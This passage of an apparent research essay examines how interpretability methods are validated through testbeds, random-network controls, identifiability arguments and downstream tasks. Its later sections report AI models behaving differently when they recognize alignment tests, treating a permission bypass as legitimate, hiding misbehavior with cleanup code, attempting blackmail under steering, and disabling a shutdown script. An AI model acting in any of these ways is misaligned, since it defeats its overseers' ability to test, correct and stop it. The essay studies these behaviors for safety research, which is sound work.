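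### Checks for interpretability testbeds

These cases suggest several checks for interpretability testbeds, the easiest of which is to add a trivial baseline. On InterpBench, researchers could rank components by how much their activations vary between inputs, without testing whether those activations affect the output. If this did nearly as well as established circuit-finding methods, a high score would be weak evidence that a method finds the components that affect the output. Such a baseline would be more informative than the random scores in MIB's comparison because it is designed to exploit quirks of the testbed.

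Researchers can also remove a suspected artifact, for example by rotating a compiled network's activations, and see whether the ranking changes. The very small gradients in InterpBench's networks are another possible artifact, though they seem to hurt some methods rather than help them. Removing one artifact can leave others in place, as the R² results show.

A third check is to use several generators. In DREAM4, a change in the noise alone revealed the earlier winner's weakness, and Chanin's synthetic data suggest that changing a single statistic can change the conclusion about an SAE score. Using several generators matters most for methods that learn from simulated examples. One version of AVICI, a method in Sprengel and Velten's comparison, learned from networks produced by SERGIO, the simulator they also used for their tests. Tan and colleagues' graph neural network raises the same concern.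 Testing such a method on networks from a different generator would show how much it depends on the original one.

Finally, a benchmark should include some real data, even if the correct answers are only partly known. DREAM5 revealed ENNET's weakness on *E. coli* because it included real networks alongside the simulated one. MIB does something similar, but it uses two different scores, which makes a change in ranking harder to interpret.

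### Where the comparison breaks down

Interpretability researchers have a large advantage over researchers in causal discovery because they can overwrite any activation in a model they have access to and repeat the run exactly. They also know the order in which the layers compute, so they don't need to infer the order of components from variance or other clues. CircuitLasso resembles the regression step of sortnregress, but it uses the known order of the network's layers.

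Artifacts like varsortability therefore matter more for methods that only observe activations. Such an artifact might explain the uneven results of information flow routes in MIB, though nobody has shown this. Interventions don't fully remove the problem, because the small gradients affect methods that estimate the effects of interventions.

Biologists have better outside evidence than interpretability researchers do. They can check a proposed link against experiments that measure where a protein binds to DNA, which don't depend on the inference method. The circuits worked out by hand in models such as GPT-2 small come largely from ablations, the same kind of evidence that many circuit-finding methods use. If ablation misleads because other components compensate for the ablated one, the hand-made circuit and the automated one could agree and both be wrong.

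## Is passing a testbed necessary or sufficient for trust in a method?

Trivial baselines and varied generators make it harder for a method to pass a testbed for the wrong reason. Researchers still have to judge how well a pass or a failure predicts the method's results on a real model.

To state the claims exactly, we need a method, a target model and a question. Take EAP-IG, Llama-3.1 8B, and the question of which edges the model uses for the IOI task:

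- **Sufficiency:** if EAP-IG finds the true edges in InterpBench's networks, it will also find those Llama uses for IOI.
- **Necessity:** if EAP-IG fails on InterpBench's networks, it will also fail on Llama.

Passing a testbed could be necessary for trust in a method without being sufficient, or the reverse. Whether it is either depends on what we want to learn from the method. If we only want to know whether a circuit reproduces Llama's answers, we can measure that on Llama, as MIB does. But we need a testbed to learn whether the method finds the edges that the model uses.

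### From a pass to trust

The argument for sufficiency is that if a method gave the right answers on a testbed and relied only on properties the target model shares, it will be right on the target model too.

A method can pass a testbed and still fail on a frontier model if it relies on even one property that the testbed has and the frontier model lacks. For example, a method that ablates components one at a time assumes that later components won't compensate for the loss. InterpBench's training discourages such compensation, but language models do compensate, which is known as self-repair. The method could therefore get a perfect score on InterpBench and still miss an important attention head in Llama.

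A testbed can perform the same task as the target without sharing its mechanism. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 recurrent networks that learned to track, with 100% accuracy, whether a sequence of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. The researchers tried interchange interventions on every set of hidden units in each network to find the smallest set that transferred this information more than 90% of the time. That set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

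*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested whether success in audits of fine-tuned models carries over to natural behaviors. It studied activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and SAEs on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 8B, neither of which had a planted behavior. All three methods had helped in earlier audits of fine-tuned models, although SAEs added little in AuditBench.

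The researchers first collected unexpected behaviors from the models' answers to ordinary prompts, then edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 then read each conversation and predicted whether an edit would change the behavior. An edit counted as changing the behavior if it moved the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moved the frequency by at most 15. None of the three tools improved the agent's predictions on either target. The result was similar with agents based on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and after an automated overnight search for better prompts and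 settings.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools succeeded on planted behaviors by revealing concepts that were out of place in the conversation. The cause of a natural behavior is usually something in the prompt, so nothing looks out of place. The tools often described both the cause and the behavior but not the link between them. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behavior.

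This is good evidence that passing a testbed isn't sufficient, but the task differed as well as the models. An auditor has to discover an unknown behavior, while this agent had to judge a proposed cause of a known one, so the result doesn't show that the tools would miss a hidden behavior learned in ordinary training. The agent also couldn't run interventions, and some of the edits' effects may be impossible to predict without running any.

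Researchers can check some of the shared properties before trusting a measurement. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six ways a measurement can return a plausible but wrong number. For example, in models that apply normalization in a different order, one calculation overstated an attention head's contribution to the residual stream by a factor of three. The paper links such failures to detectable warning signs, including reordered normalization and massive activations. Its evidence comes from four open models in one research program, and each failure appeared in only one or two of them.

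### From a failure to distrust

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that results on InterpBench may not represent larger models, but they argue that a method that can't find accurate circuits in such simple networks won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models. This argument for necessity assumes that advanced models are harder to interpret in every way that matters to the method.

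Plain EAP is a possible counterexample to the claim that passing a testbed is necessary. It did poorly on InterpBench, perhaps because the networks' gradients are very small, but its IOI circuits in Llama-3.1 8B had a nearly perfect CMD of 0.01. Exact edge patching scored below random on MIB's known circuit but came first on GPT-2 small. Neither case is conclusive, because a good CMD doesn't show that a method found the right edges. But both show that a method can fail on a testbed and still be useful on a language model.

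Other methods need something that small testbeds can't provide. Gupta and colleagues didn't test SAEs because the networks in their testbed each perform only one task and have too few features for a meaningful result. Natural language autoencoders use modified copies of the target model to write and read descriptions, which a network trained only to check parentheses could not do. Introspection adapters are trained on hundreds of fine-tuned models, so a single network would not be enough.

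A weaker claim still holds despite these objections. Failing on a testbed is evidence against using a method on the target model if the testbed gave the method what it needs and the cause of the failure is also present in the target. Matching-pursuit SAEs seem to fail on synthetic data because feature directions overlap, and this failure is relevant to language models because directions probably overlap there too. If plain EAP fails only because InterpBench's training produces tiny gradients, we learn little from that failure about how EAP would perform on Llama.

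This means that researchers have to find out why a method failed. They can change the suspected cause and run the method again.

### How much should a result change our minds?

Since neither strict claim holds, a testbed result is better treated as evidence that makes success on the target more or less likely. Let $W$ mean that a method works on the target. Bayes' rule gives the probability of $W$ after a pass:

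$$P(W \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(\text{pass} \mid W)\,P(W) + P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } W)\,P(\text{not } W)}$$

Suppose we give a method a 30% chance of working on the target. Suppose also that methods that work on the target pass the testbed 80% of the time, and methods that don't work pass 50% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real rates. A pass then raises the probability that the method works to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.35), or about 0.41. A failure lowers it to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.35), or about 0.15.

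The table shows how other illustrative pass rates change the result, with the same starting probability of 0.30.

| Testbed | Pass rate if the method works | Pass rate if it doesn't | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Fewer false passes | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Fewer false failures | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
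| Harder for all methods | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| A pass is strictly necessary | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0 |
| A pass is strictly sufficient | 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 0.08 |

Testbed builders can reduce false passes by including properties that cause methods to fail on language models, such as superposition, compensation and mechanisms that matter only on some inputs. They can also require a method to beat a baseline that exploits known artifacts, such as varsortability in causal discovery. Making a testbed harder in ways unrelated to the target is less useful, and may cause good methods to fail, which makes a failure less informative.

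Testbed builders can reduce false failures by checking whether a correct answer passes their test, since it may not. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the true frac_prevs circuit with averages, the circuit gave inaccurate outputs, so a method that found exactly that circuit would have failed a strict faithfulness test.

Chanin tested SAE scores on a perfect SAE and on damaged ones. A reliable score should rank the perfect SAE at the top and the damaged ones near the bottom.

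Passing several testbeds helps only to the extent that their results are independent. With the original pass rates, ten independent passes would raise the probability from 0.30 to about 0.98. But ten InterpBench networks share a training method and many of the same unrealistic properties. If a method passes one because compensation is absent, it will probably pass the others for the same reason, so the later passes add much less evidence.

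*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes grading methods on five tiers of evidence. One tier covers whether a method's results transfer to a wider scope, and another covers targeted tests of its predictions.

### Tests on random networks

Researchers can check for one kind of false pass in large models too, by running a method on a network with no relevant mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. They ran a standard analysis without correcting for multiple comparisons and got a positive result for brain activity related to the people's emotions. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on noise produce about 50 false positives.

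One way to check an interpretability method is to run it on a language model with the same architecture but randomized weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on ordinary and randomized Pythia models. In many settings, the two groups of SAEs scored similarly on reconstruction and on how well automated descriptions fit their latents. High scores on these metrics therefore can't show that an SAE found features the model learned.

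*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test. Researchers run the method on the trained model and on $B$ randomized versions, and count how many of the randomized versions score at least as well as the trained one. If the count is $r$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+r}{B+1}$$

With 20 randomized versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

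The paper applies the test to probes that detect whether a film review is positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but their results didn't differ significantly from those on the randomized versions at any layer. With only 20 randomized versions, the p-value rises to 0.095 if even one matches the trained model, so the result doesn't show that training made no difference. The gap between the trained and randomized models also tended to grow in later layers.

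A probe can classify the sentiment of reviews from a random network's activations, because even random activations differ between "wonderful" and "awful" and the probe can learn which words make a review positive. Its success doesn't show that the network computed the sentiment. Comparing a trained model with randomized versions doesn't reject every finding, though. In a second experiment, on parts of speech, the trained model's middle layers still did significantly better than the randomized versions.

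The paper calls such tests a low bar. They can show that a method would have reported something similar even if the model had learned no mechanism, but they can't show that the method identified the right mechanism. To show that, researchers need comparisons closer to the claim, such as a model with only one block of layers randomized or a partly trained model.

### When several explanations fit

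Even if a method handles random networks correctly, the evidence about its target may fit more than one explanation. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence could in principle determine it.

Suppose two components, $a$ and $b$, both copy an input $x$ that is either 0 or 1, and the network outputs the larger of the two. If we test faithfulness by setting everything outside a circuit to 0, then $a$ alone reproduces the network's output exactly, and so does $b$. The two circuits are equally small and equally faithful, so we can't use size or faithfulness to choose between them.

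An interchange intervention can provide more information. When the input is 0 and we replace only $a$ with a 1, the output becomes 1, so the circuit with only $b$ is incomplete. The same test on $b$ rules out the circuit with only $a$. We can also rule out the circuit with only $a$ by starting with an input of 1 and replacing only $a$ with a 0. The output stays at 1, but that circuit predicts 0.

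Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found more than one possible explanation at every stage of their experiments. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behavior, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Under causal tests, several algorithms could match the network, and the same algorithm could match different parts of its activations.

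This also affects testbeds with trained networks. InterpBench's main networks respond to all interventions as their prescribed algorithms predict, but other algorithms might predict the same responses. A method could be marked wrong for finding a different algorithm that fits equally well. This is less of a problem for scores that only measure whether a method finds the components that matter, because strict training limits the influence of components outside the circuit.

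Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, want researchers to state their claims in the language of causal inference. For EAP-IG on Llama, that would mean specifying:

- the estimand, the exact quantity to be estimated, such as the average change in the logit difference when one edge takes its value from a counterfactual prompt
- the class of interventions, such as interchange interventions on single edges
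- the equivalence class, which contains all the explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart
- the conditions under which the result should hold on other prompts or models

Stated this way, the quantity being estimated is the effect of each edge by itself. The claim that EAP-IG found *the* IOI circuit also implies that the circuit is unique. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They attribute this to the field's unsettled terminology and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

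They also argue that success on a proxy task justifies a stronger conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would work on the proxy and fail on the real goal. A testbed is such a proxy. A method that passes on a network with one clear circuit might still report an arbitrary choice among several circuits in Llama.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits, and distinguishes two ways to narrow the set. When many predictive models, such as probes, fit the same data, researchers can restrict which explanations they allow. When a network has several sufficient causes, researchers usually need more varied interventions, as in the example with $a$ and $b$.

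We don't always need a unique explanation. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may only require finding the group of dimensions that holds some related concepts, while editing a particular fact requires separating the individual elements. A method could therefore be trustworthy for steering Llama but not for editing it, even with the same testbed score.

### Validating one explanation directly

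Researchers can sometimes check a method's explanation on the target itself instead of inferring from a testbed that the method is reliable. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) propose four axioms for this in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*. They treat the explanation as a program whose steps correspond to steps of the network. One function translates activations into the program's symbols, and another translates symbols back into activations.

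Two of the axioms require the program's intermediate values to match the network's, and the other two require the network's output to stay the same when parts of the program replace parts of the network. Each pair has one axiom for single steps and one for the whole sequence of steps up to a given point. The axioms for whole sequences matter because small errors can add up. If each of 20 steps is wrong on a different 3% of inputs, the sequence could be wrong on 60% of inputs.

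The axioms allow an error rate of up to $\epsilon$, which researchers estimate from test inputs. If they find no violations in 1,000 independent inputs, for example, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.4% for inputs of that kind.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues had studied. They point out that the original evidence mostly concerned single steps and didn't test whether errors build up. They also studied a small transformer that decides whether ten logical conditions on five variables can all be true at once. It first identifies the conditions, then evaluates them under different true/false assignments to the variables.

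They believe that the axioms are necessary for a valid explanation but may not always be sufficient. The axioms require a complete program for the computation, which researchers don't have for most behaviors of large models. Two different programs could also both satisfy the axioms, so the axioms don't solve the problem of identifiability.

Testbeds could show how well such checks work. Researchers could write both correct and subtly wrong explanations of InterpBench networks and see which ones fail the axioms. If many wrong explanations passed, the check would need more demanding interventions before anyone relied on it for a language model.

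## How have research groups weighed testbeds against downstream tasks?

A testbed can show whether a method finds the right mechanism in one network, but not whether the method is useful. Some research groups now judge methods mainly by downstream tasks, which are practical goals that people can describe without mentioning interpretability. Researchers can run such a test without knowing the model's true mechanism, as long as they have correct answers for the task and a simpler method to compare with.

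### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on downstream tasks. Their team had worked extensively on SAEs but had no list of true features to check them against. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible.

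The researchers trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, even when a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's refusals) disguised it. The training data contained harmful and harmless requests with four kinds of jailbreak. The test data came from other datasets and used two new jailbreaks. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of words in a dangerous-sounding text.

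They expected SAEs to do well on these unfamiliar requests because a probe that reads only a few latents should rely on the main concepts, whereas an ordinary linear probe can use every dimension of the activations and might pick up accidental patterns. But the ordinary probe did better, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar requests and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap between single latents and the ordinary probe.

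The SAE lost some of the relevant information. When the researchers trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, the probe's score fell by 0.002 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Testing an SAE only on familiar inputs can therefore fail to reveal that it has lost information the task needs.

The researchers couldn't tell how much of the failure came from the SAEs. The SAEs might have missed the right concepts, or harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts. In hindsight, they were unsure whether even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on this task.

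They nevertheless decided to deprioritize fundamental research on SAEs, citing other groups' negative results as well as their own. They expected SAEs to remain helpful for exploring unexplained behavior. But they thought a major advance should have produced more clear wins over simple baselines by then, and speculated that the field had overinvested in them.

### Probes on 113 datasets

One of those parallel projects, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), tested SAE probes much more broadly, on 113 classification tasks such as recognizing front-page headlines. The researchers made the tasks harder by using little training data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or a change in the type of text.

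In most of these comparisons, they picked whichever probe did best on validation data, as a practitioner might, and measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved results on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse. Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful gain with scarce or unbalanced data either.

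An SAE latent can fail on new text. One latent that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. It therefore represented something narrower than its label suggested.

The choice of baseline also made a large difference. On 19.6% of the datasets in one comparison, SAE probes that took each latent's highest value anywhere in the text beat ordinary probes that read only the last token. This share fell to 8.7% when the researchers added a baseline that could also draw on the whole text. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a pattern throughout the project, with promising results disappearing once the researchers found a strong baseline.

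SAEs were more useful for finding problems in the data. One latent flagged many sentences that a well-known dataset had labeled grammatical, and often the dataset's label was wrong. Ordinary logistic regression could also find such errors, but the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabeled sentences. Smith and colleagues also used an SAE to find a flaw in their data: only the harmless requests included questions, so a probe could have identified them by their question marks. The researchers corrected the data before the comparison, so their ordinary probe benefited from the SAE too.

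### Steering toward a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two tasks in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. One was to detect whether a text contains a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and the other was to make the model include that concept in its answers. The comparison used 500 concepts for each layer tested.

For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on three points: how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction, and how fluent it was. The score is the harmonic mean of these ratings:

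$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}+\frac{1}{c}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the overall score 0. A method that repeats the concept but produces a poor answer therefore can't score well.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a form of fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
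| Difference in average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen using labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting, which means telling the model to include the concept, steered better than any other method. SAEs also did worse than a method that subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. That method takes far less computation than training an SAE.

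However, the SAE scores depend on how researchers choose and describe the latents. The concepts came from automatically written descriptions of the latents. If a description was wrong, the latent scored low for failing to steer toward a concept it didn't represent. Wu and colleagues accept that this explains at least part of the poor performance.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) supports this objection. It finds that SAEs steer almost as well as LoRA when a supervised procedure selects and labels their latents. This is a large improvement, but LoRA was well behind prompting in the original comparison. The procedure also relies on supervision, while much of the appeal of SAEs was that they could find concepts without it.

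The table also shows that a method's performance on one downstream task may be a poor guide to its performance on another. Linear probes were second best at detecting concepts but nearly the worst at steering. Across the nine methods with both scores, the rank correlation between the two tasks is 0.33, or 0.67 without linear probes. This agreement is no better than that between MIB's known circuit and its language models, even though both AxBench tasks use the same models and concepts. A group that replaces testbeds with a downstream task therefore still can't assume that its results transfer to other tasks.

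These negative results also overlap, because all three projects used Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained for Gemma 2 models. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main tests with different SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, which makes a fault specific to Gemma Scope a less likely explanation. But none of the three comparisons used a frontier model.

### Proxy tasks and their critics

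Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, turned these lessons into a general approach. The team had given up its goal of almost completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Its researchers now start from a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. They then choose a proxy task, which is a task on current models that objectively measures progress toward that goal. They try simple methods such as prompting, steering and probes before more complicated ones.

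The team argues that it had previously measured the wrong thing. It spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active latents, but nobody knew what researchers could do with a somewhat smaller error. It learned more from the probing experiments because their results had a clear meaning. Team member Neel Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is "probably dead", according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him.

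Under its new approach, the team is skeptical of many testbeds. It thinks toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 small, and model organisms are so different from frontier models that researchers can easily study quirks that don't generalize. It therefore expects projects that use them to have an especially convincing goal and proxy task. But the team also praises the 2025 auditing game, in which teams had to find a planted objective, as a task that tests whether researchers understand a model. A testbed can thus be a good proxy task if success would bring researchers closer to a practical goal.

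Proxy tasks can mislead in much the same way as testbeds. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it explicitly writes that it should lie, which could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the pragmatic approach but describes misleading proxies as its main risk, because the harder researchers optimize for a task, the more likely it is to drift from its original purpose.

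Other critics defend the search for deeper understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that major discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Someone replied that nearly all progress comes from smaller steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers pursue both understanding and measurable results, the results will crowd out understanding. Its example is natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions can be wrong, and nobody can trace which part of an activation produced them.

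Google DeepMind concedes that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and its team disagrees about how much of it there should be. But it argues that the field currently has too much, so the next researcher to join would do more good with a practical project. Results such as AxBench can't settle this judgment about how to divide effort, because they show that current SAEs are not very useful for certain tasks, but not what a more complete understanding of a model would make possible.

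The two sides also share members. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who has helped build several testbeds, wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with a group that included Nanda and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind. When Smith and colleagues explained their doubts about SAEs, they referred readers to that paper's list of problems.

### White-box methods in audits of released models

Google DeepMind's main example of successful pragmatic work comes from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's alignment tests had unexpectedly stopped finding misaligned behavior. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

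Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic made a steering vector for awareness of being tested and subtracted it from a model's activations. The model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

This is good evidence that white-box methods can be useful on a frontier model, because the ordinary tests had stopped working and steering revealed behavior they had missed. It is less clear that the model would misbehave 8% of the time if it believed a situation was real. The vector might also have contained concepts related to misbehavior, and so caused some of the behavior the researchers observed. Google DeepMind doubts this happened but considers it important to check. Lindsey's team also found several vectors that stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it attempt blackmail. The measured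 rate therefore depends on the choice of vector, and without a known true rate, the researchers could not tell which vector was right.

Anthropic also uses tools that read activations without changing them. It reports the results in system cards, which describe how a developer tested a model. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* (2026) gives two examples of conclusions from recent cards. One is that the model regarded bypassing its permissions as a legitimate strategy. The other is that the model knew its cleanup code was hiding misbehavior.

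Such conclusions describe what a model believed, but they often imply a causal claim. Learning that a model considered a bypass legitimate is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have refrained from using it. The post also points out that most case studies in system cards omit what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone. Without that comparison, we usually can't tell how much evidence the white-box tools added.

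### Explaining behavior that nobody planted

The same post describes CHIVE, the automated procedure behind Karvonen and colleagues' study of prompt edits. In that study, which provides the missing comparison, an agent with such tools predicted the effects of the edits no better than one that saw only the transcript. For each unexpected behavior, CHIVE runs 5 to 15 experiments and collects 30 responses to each edited prompt. A separate judge then scores how well the experiments support the resulting explanation.

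The researchers ran thousands of these investigations. They score predictions only against the measured effects of the edits, not against the written explanations, because a language model wrote the explanations and many could be incomplete or partly wrong. This way they know the correct answers without planting any behavior, which avoids the main weakness of model organisms.

The agent could use its tool up to five times per question, and the tool helped on some of them. For example, a natural language autoencoder's description pointed toward the misleading parameter names that caused Gemma's mistake about randomNum. On other questions, the tools missed the cause or misled the agent, and these failures canceled out the gains.

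The researchers had more success with a method that needs no access to activations. They trained two Qwen models, the larger with 397 billion parameters, to predict how edits would change their own behavior. Both models improved on new investigations. They also became better at predicting whether removing a hint from the prompt would change their answers, though their training had included no such examples.

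The CHIVE post concludes that causal claims in system cards based on these tools are only suggestive until researchers test them with interventions. It also lists reasons the tools might do better in real audits. Most of CHIVE's behaviors are simple, such as coding mistakes, while audits often concern more sophisticated behavior that a model may represent more clearly. Auditors can also focus on unusually specific or surprising readings. These reasons are plausible, but nobody has tested them with a comparable baseline.

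### What a downstream result leaves open

A method can succeed on a downstream task without finding the information that researchers care about. In AxBench, a classifier that only counts words reached an AUROC of 0.914 at detecting concepts, just behind the best SAE result of 0.917. The classifier uses no information about the model's activations. It works because language models wrote the texts, and the texts that contain a concept use characteristic words. A high detection score in AxBench therefore doesn't show that a method has found how Gemma represents a concept. The 2025 auditing game had a similar shortcut, because a search of the training data could find documents about the planted objective.

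A method can also lose only because the baseline is already good enough. On the harmful-intent task, the linear probe scored 0.999, so even a perfect list of Gemma's features could not have done noticeably better. The result is a good reason to use the probe for detecting harmful requests, but weaker evidence about whether SAEs find real features.

A testbed could help separate these questions. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, and they suggest testing this on toy models whose features are known. Researchers could do this by training probes on the latents of Chanin's perfect SAE for synthetic data, changing which features tend to occur together, and comparing the results with those of ordinary probes. If probes on the perfect SAE didn't outperform ordinary probes either, an SAE's failure to do so would be little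 evidence of its quality.

Chanin makes a broader case for testbeds. Researchers improve SAEs through many small changes, keeping those that raise a benchmark score. If the score is unreliable, they can spend this effort on changes that don't help. Basing a score on a practical task doesn't guarantee that it is reliable. The most reliable score in Chanin's audit uses the 113 probing datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, but two scores based on a method for removing bias from classifiers, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, failed. At one setting, changing only the random seed produced targeted probe perturbation scores with a standard deviation equal to 23% of their average.

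Some downstream tasks don't require looking inside the model. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about whether to prioritize finishing its math problems or allowing the shutdown. Once they stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied. In CHIVE, too, anyone who can query the model can find the correct answer by making the edit and counting the responses.

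One of the CHIVE researchers expects interpretability to be most useful where such experiments are impractical. For example, a model might refrain from seriously harming someone only because it suspects it is being tested, without saying so. It is very hard to build a realistic test that gives a model the chance to do serious harm. A model might also give answers with flaws too subtle for people to notice. But in such cases, researchers also can't easily check whether an interpretability tool is right.

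Planted behaviors can avoid this problem because the builders know the answer and can hide it from the auditor. To check the Sonnet 4.5 result, researchers could train two models that both recognize tests, one that behaves well only when it detects a test and one that behaves well everywhere. A reliable steering vector should reveal misbehavior in the first model and none in the second. Narrow fine-tuning might make the difference easier to find than it would be in a frontier model, so success wouldn't prove that the 8% figure is accurate. But if the vector also made the second model misbehave, researchers would have good reason to doubt that figure.
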